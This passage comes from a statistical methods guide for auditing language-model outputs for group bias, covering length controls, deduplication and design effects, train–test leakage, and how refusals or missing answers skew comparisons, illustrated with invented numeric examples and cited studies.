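Adjusting for length instead shows whether the model's responses to the groups differ in content when they are the same length. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues wanted to know this when they cited similar average lengths as evidence that differences in tone came from word choice. Like Nghiem and colleagues, they specified the length in the prompt, so they learned little about how much the models would have written otherwise.

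The direct effect also helps a developer decide what to fix. Making answers equally long could restore a recommendation that group B loses only because its answers are short, but it would leave part of the problem in place if group B gets fewer recommendations per word. The direct effect and the effect through length can also cancel out. If group A gets four recommendations in 200 words and group B gets four in 250, the total effect on recommendations is zero, but group B has to read more to get the same number.

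A model can be unfair even when the direct effect is small. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied a hiring test in which a model reasons in writing before it accepts or rejects a résumé. The sentences in that reasoning, such as a remark that the candidate was overqualified, accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. That estimate has the usual weakness of mediation analysis, because an early leaning towards rejection could produce both the sentence and the decision. But if it is roughly right, adjusting for the reasoning would remove most of the disparity from the results without changing who was rejected. Adjusting for length can likewise hide the help that a group loses through shorter answers.

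Some differences in length are reasonable responses to what a user has written. Abeliuk and colleagues warn that making responses equal across users could erase legitimate adaptation to context. A user who asks for a quick reply should get one, whatever group the model infers from the request. This defence is weak when length varies with the user's name, because a name doesn't indicate how much advice someone wants. The defence is harder to judge when length varies with register, since "could you perhaps guide me" can be both a habit of speech and a request for a different kind of help. Asking people who write that way which answer they prefer would help to separate the two.

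## Ways to hold length fixed and what each costs

To estimate the direct effect, an auditor needs to compare the groups' answers at the same length. The auditor can ask the model for a set length, or let lengths vary and then cut the answers, scale the measurements by length, match answers of similar length, or adjust for length in a regression. These methods can give different results, even on the same answers.

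### Asking the model for a length

The easiest method is to specify a length in the prompt. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues asked for 120 to 150 words, and the averages for the eight identities ran from 150.0 to 155.5 words in GPT-4 and from 145.9 to 152.4 in LLaMA. GPT-4 tended to overshoot for every identity, but for an audit, similar lengths across identities matter more than staying within the requested range. Even when the averages are equal, the spreads can differ, which matters for any measure that doesn't rise linearly with length, such as a VADER score.

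An upper limit gives much weaker control. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) told five small open models to answer Reddit questions in under 50 words. All five averaged fewer than 50, but Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.8 words, 2.8 times Qwen2.5-7B's 11.9. The limit would leave just as much room for a group cue to shorten a single model's answers.

A high word limit can make answers longer. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They set limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, and also asked with no limit. With the 1,000-word limit, the models wrote between 280 and 881 words, and every model wrote more than it did with no limit. The limit may have served as a target.

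Models are also less accurate at hitting long targets. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) tested three small models and found that their errors grew with text length, both when they estimated how much they had written and when they aimed for a set length. Llama-3.1-8B was better at counting words than tokens and stayed closer to limits given in words. Length instructions are therefore most reliable for short answers, and an auditor should measure the actual length of the responses.

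A more serious problem is that the instruction can suppress the behaviour under audit. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also fixed the format, asking for actions to take, example phrases, a common mistake and a short plan. A model that would otherwise have given some users a plan and others only encouragement had to give everyone a plan. Equal answers under this instruction would be weak evidence that the model gives users equal answers without it.

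A word limit alone can have a similar effect. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan compared each answer with a professional debater's list of arguments for and against, and measured the share of those arguments that the answer asserted. This share fell for every model as the limit tightened. Suppose a model, given enough space, ends its career advice by mentioning discrimination law to one group but not the other. A 50-word limit could remove that point, and the audit would then find no difference.

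Their design also suggests a remedy, which is to run the audit at several lengths and once with no length instruction. Comparing groups under the same instruction avoids the selection bias described in the previous section, because the auditor sets the instruction and the group cue can't change it. This advantage disappears if the auditor then keeps only the answers of the requested length. The design also requires many responses. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan needed 6,720, with six length conditions and five runs of each question.

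### Cutting every text to the same length

An auditor who already has the answers can cut them all to a common length. This makes the lengths exactly equal, unlike instructing the model to write to a set length, but it discards text and often whole answers.

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, used this method to test whether a detector of AI-written text that OpenAI released in 2019 flags autistic people's own writing more often than other people's. They compared Reddit posts from 13 autism forums with posts from 12 general ones, though forum is only a rough guide to who is autistic. Posts from the autism forums were shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so length could have produced a false difference.

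They ran the test on all the posts, with word count as one of the factors in a regression. They then kept only posts of more than 300 words, cut each to exactly 300, and ran it again:

| | All posts | Posts cut to 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 59,947 | 33,216 |
| Flagged, autism forums | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Flagged, general forums | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Odds ratio | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the detector flags a post from the autism forums divided by the odds for a post from the general forums, adjusted for features such as sentence length. It was statistically significant in both tests, so the disparity remained when every text had the same length. This is good evidence that length alone didn't produce the disparity.

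The odds ratio may have risen because length had been hiding part of the disparity, but chance and the change in sample could also account for some of the rise. The published standard errors give overlapping 95% intervals of 1.09 to 1.42 for all posts and 1.24 to 1.81 for the shortened ones. The 300-word minimum removed 45% of the posts, probably including a disproportionate number from the autism forums.

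Cutting the posts may have mattered less than this selection. Chambers and Kelley had already limited posts to 480 tokens, perhaps 350 to 400 words, so cutting them to 300 words removed at most about a quarter of the detector's input. Running the detector on the uncut versions of the 33,216 longer posts would separate the effect of the cut from that of the selection.

In an output audit, cutting means comparing the opening of a long answer with the whole of a short one. If every answer in the invented audit ended with a list of places to get help, a cut at 150 words would remove the list from most of group A's answers but leave it in many of group B's. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model offers group A less help. Cutting works better for measures of running text, such as the type-token ratio, than for judges, who strongly preferred complete answers to cut ones in Soumik's tests.

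### Dividing by length or by its logarithm

Scaling keeps the whole text and adjusts the score for length. The simplest version is a rate per 100 words, but a count may not grow in proportion to length, as with the stock disclaimers discussed earlier.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, had this problem when they compared the written reasoning of models with transcripts of people thinking aloud. They scored each text 0, 1 or 2 on 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or going back to correct one. On problems that both had attempted, the median text was 475 words for models and 326 for people, and longer texts contained more elements. They therefore multiplied each score by

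log(368) / log(number of words in the text)

The median length across all these texts was 368 words, so a text of that length keeps its score.

They chose the logarithm because no element can score above 2, and because each doubling of length added a similar amount to the total score in the human texts. Log length explained 41% of the variation in people's totals and 58% of the variation in models' totals, while plain length explained 35% and 6%. For texts at the two medians, dividing by log length lowers the model's score relative to the person's by 6%, while dividing by plain length would lower it by 31%.

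Their evidence supports using a logarithm, but not quite this formula. If each doubling of length adds the same amount to the score, the score follows a straight line against log length. Dividing by log length removes the effect of length only if that line also passes through zero for a text of one word. Suppose a 326-word text has a total score of 10, and each doubling adds 2 points. A 475-word text that differs only in length would then score 11.1, and its score would still be 4% higher after dividing by log length.

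The result also depends on the unit of length. If Li and colleagues had counted characters, at six per word, the correction between the two medians would have been about 5% instead of 6%. A regression on log length avoids both problems because it estimates the starting level from the data, and changing the unit only adds the same constant to every log length.

Scaling and regression can also be combined. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) counts phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" per 1,000 characters of a model's reasoning, then includes log length in a regression on those rates. The regression can account for dependence on length that the division failed to remove or introduced.

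### Matching and stratifying

An auditor can match answers, comparing only those of similar length, or stratify them, comparing answers within length bands and averaging the results, as Liu and Shu did with forum comments. Neither method assumes a particular shape for the relationship between length and the outcome, but both need the groups' lengths to overlap, as does AlpacaEval's regression.

Chacón Sartori and García (2026), in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, matched answers to check whether a new method had won by producing longer ones. The method, GADMEC, selects passages from research papers for a model to use in its answer. An AI judge compared the resulting answers with those from a simpler method, on 200 questions in each of two fields. These are GADMEC's win rates, in percent, as the permitted difference in length shrinks:

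| Largest difference in length | Computer science | Materials science |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 400 characters | 53.3 | 56.3 |
| 200 characters | 50.0 | 56.1 |
| 100 characters | 50.9 | 58.7 |
| 50 characters | 44.8 | 54.8 |

In computer science, the win rate falls from 57.4% to 50.0% when the comparison is limited to answers that differ by 200 characters or less, which suggests that length produced the advantage. The evidence is limited because only about half of the pairs were that close in length, judging by the subset sizes the paper reports. The 95% interval for the 50.0% win rate runs from 39.8% to 60.4%, which includes the original 57.4%.

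The table also shows that an auditor can change the result by choosing a different character limit. In computer science, GADMEC is slightly ahead at 400 characters but behind at 50. Chacón Sartori and García had committed to 200 characters before running the analysis, so they couldn't choose the limit that gave the result they wanted.

Comparing only answers of similar length can leave very few pairs. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested medical versions of several language models against the original models on 516 questions. For four of them, only 6 to 50 questions had two answers of similar length. With 50 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and six pairs provide almost no evidence. The check was more useful for other models. The medical version of Apertus-8B won 75.3% of all comparisons but only 59.5% of those with similar lengths, so length explained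 part of its advantage.

Stratifying similarly gives noisier estimates when a band has few answers. Suppose the invented audit has five length bands, each with 100 answers per group. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 in every band, the average difference has a standard error of 0.063. Now suppose group B has only 4 answers in one band and 124 in each of the others. If the auditor gives the five bands equal weight, as Liu and Shu did, the standard error nearly doubles to 0.115. Giving the sparse band less weight reduces the noise, but the result then mostly describes the other lengths.

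Sometimes the answers being compared don't overlap in length. When Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan sorted answers by their actual length, some models had none in the longest bands. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a different version of the problem in a pronoun-swap test, where the swap changes the length of every sentence by the same amount, so length and gender never vary separately. This mattered little in that test because the versions had identical token counts. But if a model added the same 50-word disclaimer to every answer for one group and the answers were otherwise equally long, no method could separate the effect of the extra length from that of the group.

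### Regression with length as a covariate

Regression uses all the answers, including those with no counterpart of similar length in the other group. The simplest version is

outcome = starting level + b × group + c × length

Here c is the change in the outcome per extra word, and b is the estimated difference between groups at equal length. The length-controlled win rates described earlier use the same idea.

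*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) used regression to adjust for length in an experiment on empathy. The researchers removed an empathy-related pattern of internal activity from the model Gemma and had GPT-4o score its answers. The score for recognising what the user felt and thought fell by 0.40 points. But GPT-4o gave 0.0067 points more for each extra word, and with length in the regression the drop was only 0.17. Comparing answers to the same prompt reduced it to 0.13, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.35 to a rise of 0.08. The researchers relied instead on a classifier that didn't reward length, which still showed a drop. Such a measure, if available, may be a better choice than correcting one that length distorts.

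Regression and matching give similar results when lengths are already similar. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compared fictional patient descriptions that models wrote with and without a detailed map of the patient's thinking. Pairing the descriptions closest in length left a median difference of 16 words, and the effect of the map remained large. A regression on log word count kept 92.4% of the effect on one rating and 93.7% on another.

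When lengths differ more, it matters whether the regression includes a term for the group. Krishnappa and colleagues scored their five models with BERTScore precision, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a human reply. The largest difference between two models was 0.63 standard deviations, and the models ranked almost exactly from shortest answers to longest. They then fitted one line to the answers of all five models, with word count as the only predictor, and compared the residuals. The largest difference fell to 0.09, but for MoverScore, another similarity score, it fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

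They point out that fitting a separate line to each model would have erased every difference, because the leftovers from each line average zero. But they could also have used one slope for all the models with a separate starting level for each. Without those levels, the line absorbs part of any real difference that happens to go along with length. With two groups, the difference that survives is

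true difference at equal length × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between group and length. In the invented audit, if lengths had a standard deviation of 25 words within each group, r² would be 0.5 and half of a real difference would vanish. The figure of 0.09 may therefore be too low. Length probably does explain most of the original 0.63, though, because BERTScore precision favours short answers when the human replies are short.

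A score's correlation with length across a whole dataset can be completely different from its correlation within each part. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) studied a score computed from a model's internal components and meant to track unfair answers. Across several sets of answers, the score had a correlation of −0.758 with length, which suggested that it measured length instead. But the sets used different prompts and differed about 38-fold in average length. Within one set, the score's correlation was −0.025 with length and 0.690 with unfairness. The answers in that set averaged only 10 tokens, so we can't tell from them how the score behaves on long answers.

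The shape of the curve matters too. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) tracked a model's internal state as it worked through a problem and measured how direct its path was, dividing the distance between start and end by the total distance travelled. Longer paths are less direct for purely mechanical reasons. For example, a random walk of N steps ends roughly √N steps from its start, so its directness falls in proportion to 1/√N.

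Harder programming problems led to longer paths. In the reasoning models, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 before correcting for length and +0.41 after a regression on log length. Gjølbye and colleagues tried three other corrections and compared the results of each with those from log length. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a regression on 1/√N, −0.003 for taking logarithms of both directness and length, and −0.62 for sorting the paths into length bands. Reasoning models still differed from ordinary ones under all four corrections, but the size of the difference varied, so reporting only one correction would give a false impression of precision.

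### Eight answers and four results

A small example shows how such disagreements arise. Suppose a model makes one recommendation per 50 words but never more than three, whichever group it is writing for. It writes four answers for each group:

| Words in the answer | Recommendations | Answers, group A | Answers, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 150 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 250 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

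As in the invented audit, the answers average 200 words for group A and 150 for group B. Group A gets three recommendations on average and group B gets two, so the total effect is a loss of one recommendation for group B. The direct effect is zero because the model follows the same rule for both groups.

Matching on length gives a difference of zero between the groups, which overlap only at 250 words, where both get three recommendations. A regression on group and word count gives group A 0.60 more recommendations at equal length, or 0.38 more if it uses log word count. Fitting one line without a group term, as Krishnappa and colleagues did, leaves a difference of 0.55.

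The regression goes wrong because it treats every extra word as adding the same number of recommendations. In group B, going from 50 to 250 words adds two recommendations, while in group A, going from 150 to 250 adds none. The regression's slope falls between the two groups' rates, at 0.008 recommendations per word. At that rate, the 50-word gap between the groups' averages explains only 0.4 of the missing recommendation, and the regression attributes the other 0.6 to the group. The logarithm bends the line in the right direction, but not sharply enough.

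Matching gives the right answer here partly by luck. It uses only four of the eight answers and leaves out the short ones, which all belong to group B. If the model would have given group A two recommendations in 50 words, the direct effect at that length would be one recommendation. But the eight answers would be the same, and matching would still give zero. To tell the two situations apart, the auditor would have to collect some 50-word answers for group A, most likely by asking the model for them.

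## Repeated responses and what removing them changes

The corrections for length treat every answer as separate evidence, but models often repeat an answer word for word or nearly so. Keeping these copies can make an audit look far more precise than it is. Deleting them, which is called deduplication, can create a large difference between groups or hide one.

### Why models repeat themselves

A low temperature is one cause, because it makes a model favour the likeliest tokens more strongly. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives the standard formula, in which z is the score the model assigns to a token:

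probability of a token = exp(z / temperature) / sum of exp(z / temperature) over all tokens

If two possible openings have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.2 changes them to 88% and 12%. Two runs then start the same way 79% of the time instead of 52%. Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens and so makes answers repeat more often.

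At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so every run should be identical. In practice, servers process requests in batches, which can change the results slightly. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different completions.

A temperature of zero also changes what the audit measures. Suppose a model gives either a stereotyped or a neutral one-word answer, and the stereotyped one appears 60% of the time for group A and 45% for group B. At temperature zero, those rates become 100% and 0%.

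Short answers repeat more often than long ones. As a rough illustration, if two runs agree on each successive word with a probability of 0.95, two 20-word answers match completely 36% of the time, two 30-word answers 21% of the time, and two 150-word answers almost never. Deduplication can therefore remove more of the data for a group that gets shorter answers, even if the model is no more repetitive with that group.

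Narrow prompts and fixed formats also make responses repeat. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave each model 31 requests for a one-word answer, four times each. When the request was to name a tree, 94% of the answers were "oak". Even when it was simply to pick a word, 41% were "serendipity". Requesting the reply in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, raised that share to 64% and reduced the number of different words from 52 to 36.

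Most of this change came from different models converging on the same answer, not from each model repeating itself more. Parikh measured repetition within a model by dividing the number of different answers by the number of runs. The average across models fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.39. Hermes 4 fell from 0.71 to 0.52, or from about 2.8 different answers in four runs to 2.1. Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 0.30 to 0.27, but the lowest possible score was 0.25, for four identical answers.

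Over all 31 requests, XML made the models' answers converge about as much as JSON did, YAML and CSV had no reliable effect, and square brackets made the answers slightly more varied. A format can also change which answer a model repeats. When asked to name an occupation, Claude Fable 5 never said "carpenter" in ordinary chat but said it in 90% of JSON replies. An audit of stereotypes about work could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which of the two formats it used.

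A group cue could affect repetition in the same way, by making one answer much more likely than the others, though Parikh did not compare social groups.

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that an auditor's own software may cache a reply and return it whenever the same request is repeated, producing copies that the model didn't generate. If this happened for only one group, that group would seem to get more repetitive answers. Lin suggests turning caching off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt. Turning it off is safer, because an identifier changes the prompt.

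### What users receive and what deduplication leaves

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate its estimand. For many audits, this is the share of users in each group who would receive a stereotyped answer. If a model gives the same stereotyped text to 70 users, 70 users have received it, and deduplication would count them as one. Suppose three groups each get 100 answers:

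| Group | Stereotyped answers | Neutral answers | Stereotyped share as served | Share after deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 copies of one text | 30 different texts | 70% | 1 in 31 (3%) |
| B | 70 different texts | 30 different texts | 70% | 70% |
| C | 3 different texts | 97 different texts | 3% | 3% |

The model treats groups A and B equally on this measure, but deduplication creates a gap of 67 percentage points between them and hides the real gap of 67 points between A and C.

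Deduplicating both groups' answers together can also create a false difference between the groups. Suppose a model gives both groups the same 40 stereotyped texts, once each, along with 60 different neutral texts per group. If the auditor pools the answers and keeps the first copy of each, and group A comes first in the file, group A keeps all 40 stereotyped texts and group B keeps none. The auditor would report rates of 40% and 0%, although the model's rate was 40% for both groups.

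Deduplication also distorts measures of how alike a group's answers are. Of all possible pairs of group A's 100 answers in the table, 49% are two copies of the same text, with a cosine similarity of 1. If every other pair has a similarity of 0.5, the group's homogeneity is 0.74 before deduplication and 0.5 after.

Repeated responses can also occur when researchers use models to simulate survey respondents. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) drew demographic profiles at random to match a target population, so some profiles came up more than once. At temperature zero, identical profiles give identical answers. The paper avoids this by sampling answers at random, but it also argues that repeated profiles can reflect how common those profiles are in the population. Deleting the repeats would give rare combinations of traits too much weight.

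Deduplication is appropriate when the copies come from a storage or logging error, or when the auditor wants to know how many different stereotyped texts a model produces. To avoid scoring the same text 70 times, an auditor can keep one copy and give it a weight of 70. This preserves the 70% rate and prevents a judge from scoring identical texts differently. Giving every distinct text a weight of 1 would have the same effect as deleting the copies.

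Auditors can also change what they estimate by counting prompts instead of responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test of Claude 2, an older model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers drew five responses per prompt but did not report how many such responses there were among the 1,640. If one was enough to count a prompt, the total was between 4 and 20, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the responses.

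Counting prompts in this way can create a difference between two groups if responses are repeated more often in one than in the other. Suppose 10% of responses are stereotyped in both groups. If group A's five responses to each prompt are always identical, 10% of its prompts produce at least one stereotyped response. If group B's five responses to each prompt are independent, 41% of its prompts do.

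### How much evidence repeated answers provide

Suppose an auditor sends a model 200 prompts, five times each, and gets 1,000 responses. If the five responses to each prompt always received the same score, the last four would add nothing to the auditor's knowledge of how the model behaves across prompts. The audit would have 200 observations, not 1,000. For cases in between, the survey statistician Leslie Kish defined the design effect:

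design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of responses per prompt, and r is the correlation between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. With m at 5 and r at 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, so the 1,000 responses are equivalent to about 238 independent ones. An auditor who treated all 1,000 as independent would report margins of error about half as wide as they should be.

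Deduplication doesn't solve this problem, because r measures agreement between scores, not similarity of wording. If five differently worded answers all recommend the same treatment, they are perfectly correlated on that outcome, but deduplication would keep all five.

Even a weak correlation between responses to the same prompt can greatly reduce the effective sample size when each prompt has many responses. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Gemini models flatter users or agree with them, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation was 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the design effect was 5.15 and the effective sample size was about 1,716. The published confidence intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow. The differences between generations of Gemini were large enough to remain significant when the researchers reran the test by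 prompt.

Smaller effects may lose statistical significance once repeated responses are accounted for. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, studied whether AI agents use more tokens to review poorly maintained code. In a pilot, three models each reviewed the same 45 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). When the researchers pooled the results as if all the reviews were independent, the link between code quality and token use was statistically significant (p = .044). But a pull request that takes one model many tokens to review tends to take the others many tokens too (correlation 0.581). Allowing for this raised the p-value to .19, and grouping the pull requests by software project raised it to .25.

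In the main study of 465 pull requests, Gullstrand Heander and colleagues analysed each model separately and found that better-maintained code was cheaper to review for all three. The pilot had too little data to show this link.

In that study, each pull request had a single quality score. An audit that writes different prompts for each group is in the same position, and the full design effect applies. But most output audits use the same prompts for both groups, so treating responses as independent can overstate the standard error instead of understating it. Suppose an audit has 200 prompts with five responses per group, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between a group's responses to the same prompt. Treating all the responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.045 for the difference between groups. If each prompt raises or lowers both groups' scores equally, those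 shifts cancel out and the correct standard error is 0.020. If the two groups' average scores on a prompt are unrelated, it is 0.092.

Averaging the responses to each prompt handles both cases. For each prompt, the auditor averages the five scores in each group and subtracts one average from the other, then tests the 200 differences. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) used this approach to compare health answers that the same model gave through different interfaces. It averaged three runs per question and compared the averages question by question. For yes-or-no features, such as whether an answer contained an emoji, it used the share of the three runs that had the feature.

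An auditor who wants to keep the individual responses can use clustered standard errors instead. These leave the estimated difference unchanged but calculate its uncertainty from the variation between prompts, with each prompt treated as a cluster. A multilevel model does something similar by giving each prompt its own baseline. Both methods need enough clusters. Lin warns that ordinary clustered errors can be too small with fewer than about 20, while Didenko and colleagues cite a minimum of roughly 50.

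Responses can also be related in more than one way. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models shift their political stance to match a user's wording or background. All 40 comparisons of different wordings were significant before the researchers clustered the results by topic, and 38 remained significant afterwards. Some of those 38 may still be false positives because there were only ten topics. In the tests of user background, models answered the same survey questions for many invented users, so the researchers clustered the results by question. The gap between the answers given to liberal and conservative users remained significant in all six models for which they report this check.

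Whether to cluster also depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated runs of one prompt can be independent draws from the model's possible answers to that prompt, though they are not like answers from different people. All 1,000 responses count as separate evidence if the claim is only about these 200 prompts, but if it is about career advice in general, the sample is the 200 prompts.

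For such general claims, an auditor with a fixed budget learns more from new prompts than from more runs of the same ones. Repeated responses to one prompt are never worth more than 1/r independent responses, however many there are. When r is 0.8, that limit is 1.25, and five runs already provide 1.19. But the auditor should still repeat at least some of the prompts, because a single run of each can't show how much the model's answers vary by chance.

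Żatuchin, who studied how models recommend brands, found that no single number of runs suits every audit. One or two runs per question were enough to tell reliably which of 250 different questions drew more brand names, but even five runs each were not enough to do this for five versions of one question. He recommends using a pilot to choose the number of runs.

All of these methods require the auditor to know which prompts are the same. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had 195 prompt identifiers in one test but only 75 different prompts, because many identifiers differed only in a suffix that marked a repeat. If the repeats added no new information, treating the 195 as separate would make standard errors about 1.6 times too small.

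### Finding copies and near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find once the auditor has decided which differences to ignore, such as capitalization and extra spaces. Matching answers across groups also requires removing the words that name the group. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with prompts, deleting the race term and correcting "a" or "an" before checking whether the rest was identical. With answers, the auditor may also need to replace names and pronouns.

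Identifying near-copies requires a measure of similarity and a threshold. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) checked texts they had generated with a model to train other models to correct stereotypes. They removed step labels and phrases naming a group, then listed every run of five consecutive words in each text. They counted two texts as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both, was at least 0.80.

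The same threshold is stricter for short answers. Changing one word in the middle of a text alters five of its runs. In a 30-word answer, that lowers the similarity to 0.68, below the 0.80 needed to count as a near-duplicate. A 150-word answer can have three such changes, spaced well apart, and stay above 0.80. If one group gets very short answers, the auditor will find fewer near-duplicates in that group even if the model repeats itself just as much.

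Two answers can also be highly similar and still differ in a way that matters. Inserting "not" into the middle of a 150-word recommendation leaves the similarity at 0.94. If the auditor deletes one of the two versions, the result depends on which came first in the file. Auditors should therefore score answers before removing near-copies, and read some pairs above and below the similarity threshold. As with the length limit in matching, they should set the threshold before seeing the results.

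A low duplicate rate is weak evidence that a model gives a group varied answers, because texts can be formulaic without being near-copies. Raj and colleagues found rates of only 0.09% for exact duplicates and 0.05% for near-duplicates. But only 32% of four-word sequences were unique in texts that taught models to focus on the individual instead of the group, compared with 55% in texts that imagined a person who defied the stereotype.

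### Copies that leak from training data to test data

Some audits train a classifier, a program that learns to guess which group an answer belongs to, and test it on answers kept out of training. If copies of the same answer end up in both the training and the test data, a problem called leakage, the classifier can score well by memorizing texts.

Suppose an audit uses 200 prompts, and the group cue changes the wording of each answer with no pattern across prompts. For each prompt, the model gives group A one text five times and group B a different text five times. If the auditor randomly assigns 80% of the answers to training, nearly every test answer has a copy in the training set. A classifier that memorises the training texts will then be almost 100% accurate on the test set. On new prompts it would do no better than chance (50%), because it has learned nothing general about how the model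 writes for either group.

A smaller number of copies still inflates accuracy. If 40% of the test answers have a copy in the training data and the classifier guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%.

The safest remedy is to split the data by prompt, so that all answers to a prompt, from both groups, go into either training or testing. The auditor has to identify prompts by their text, because the same prompt could end up on both sides if its identifiers have repeat suffixes, like the 195 described earlier. Reworded versions of a prompt should stay together too. Deleting exact copies before a random split is weaker, because near-copies can still end up on both sides and the groups may lose different numbers of answers.

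The auditor can then check how much the two sides still overlap. Some overlap is normal because different texts use the same phrases. Raj and colleagues, who tested for copying from training texts, found that 7.0% of the five-word runs in their trained model's answers also appeared in those texts, compared with 5.3% for the untrained model, which had never seen them. None of the answers was a near-copy of a training text.

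Splitting by prompt can still leave copies of a stock text, such as a standard refusal, in both the training and test sets, because the same text appears under many prompts. If the model gives one group that text more often, a classifier that relies on it is detecting a real difference, and deleting the copies would hide that difference.

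## Refusals, errors and cut-off answers

A stock refusal is both a repeated text and an unanswered request. Requests can also fail when the server returns an error or an empty reply, the answer stops at the token limit, or the auditor's software can't read the answer's format. Any of these generation failures can distort a comparison between groups, whether the auditor keeps or drops them.

### Keeping failures and dropping them

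| Failure | If the auditor keeps it | If the auditor drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Lowers average length and most word counts | Loses mainly sensitive requests |
| Error or empty reply | Counts as zero words, or as the words of an error message | Does little harm if errors are equally common in both groups |
| Cut-off answer | Understates length and lacks any closing advice | Loses the longest answers |
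| Unreadable format | Has no score, or a wrong one | Loses answers that departed from the requested format |

Refusals are short, so even a few can noticeably lower a group's average length. In the invented audit, replacing 50 of group A's 500 answers with 20-word refusals would lower the average from 200 words to 182, even if the other 450 still averaged 200.

Refusals also resemble one another, which can raise a group's homogeneity. Suppose 30% of a group's responses are the same refusal. If the other responses answer many different requests, they might have a mean cosine of 0.2 with each other and with the refusal. The group's homogeneity then rises from 0.20 to 0.27. But if the other responses all answer one request, they might have a mean cosine of 0.5 with each other and 0.3 with the refusal. Homogeneity then falls from 0.50 to 0.46, because many pairs now consist of a refusal and an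 ordinary answer.

Dropping failures avoids these distortions, but it can leave the groups with answers to different requests. If a model refuses political questions more often for group B, group B's remaining answers will cover milder subjects than group A's. Montgomery and colleagues warn of the same bias in experiments that drop participants after treatment.

### Why answers go missing

The harm done by dropping missing answers depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases. One is that data are missing completely at random, which means the failures are unrelated to the requests or the answers, as when a server crashes at a random moment. Dropping the missing answers then makes estimates less precise but does not bias them.

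Data are called missing at random if the failures depend only on things the auditor has recorded, such as the request. Suppose group A has no failures in 500 requests and 100 flagged answers, or 20%. Group B has 50 failures and 90 flagged answers among the other 450, also 20%, so the model seems to treat the groups equally. But suppose 30 of group A's flagged answers were to the 50 requests where group B has no answer. On the 450 requests that both groups have answers to, group A has 70 flagged answers (15.6%) and group B has 90 (20%). Comparing the groups on the same requests shows a gap of 4.4 points that is absent from the overall rates. This comparison is fair if the request alone determines whether group B's answer goes missing, though it describes only those 450 requests.

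In the third case, an answer is missing because of what it would have contained. For example, a safety filter might read each finished answer and block those that contain a slur. The blocked answers are the ones the auditor most wanted to count, and the remaining answers make the model's output look cleaner than it was. Matching requests can't fix this, because answers to the same request can differ in whether they contain a slur.

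### Worst-case bounds

Even without knowing why the answers are missing, an auditor can work out how much they could matter. In the example, group B's rate would be lowest if none of the 50 missing answers deserved a flag and highest if all of them did:

- lowest rate = 90 / 500 = 18%
- highest rate = (90 + 50) / 500 = 28%

Group A's rate is 20%, so the difference between the groups could be from 2 points in group B's favour to 8 points against it. This range is as wide as group B's failure rate, 10 points. If both groups had failures, the range would be as wide as the sum of their failure rates.

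These bounds don't include sampling error. To allow for it, an auditor can calculate how many of the missing answers would have to be flagged to change the conclusion. In a simple test that ignores the pairing of requests, group B's rate would be significantly higher than group A's if at least 36 of the 50 missing answers deserved a flag. That many is implausible if the auditor reads the 50 requests and finds them harmless.

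An outcome without natural limits, such as a suggested price, has no worst case until the auditor sets a lowest and highest plausible value.

### Filling in missing answers

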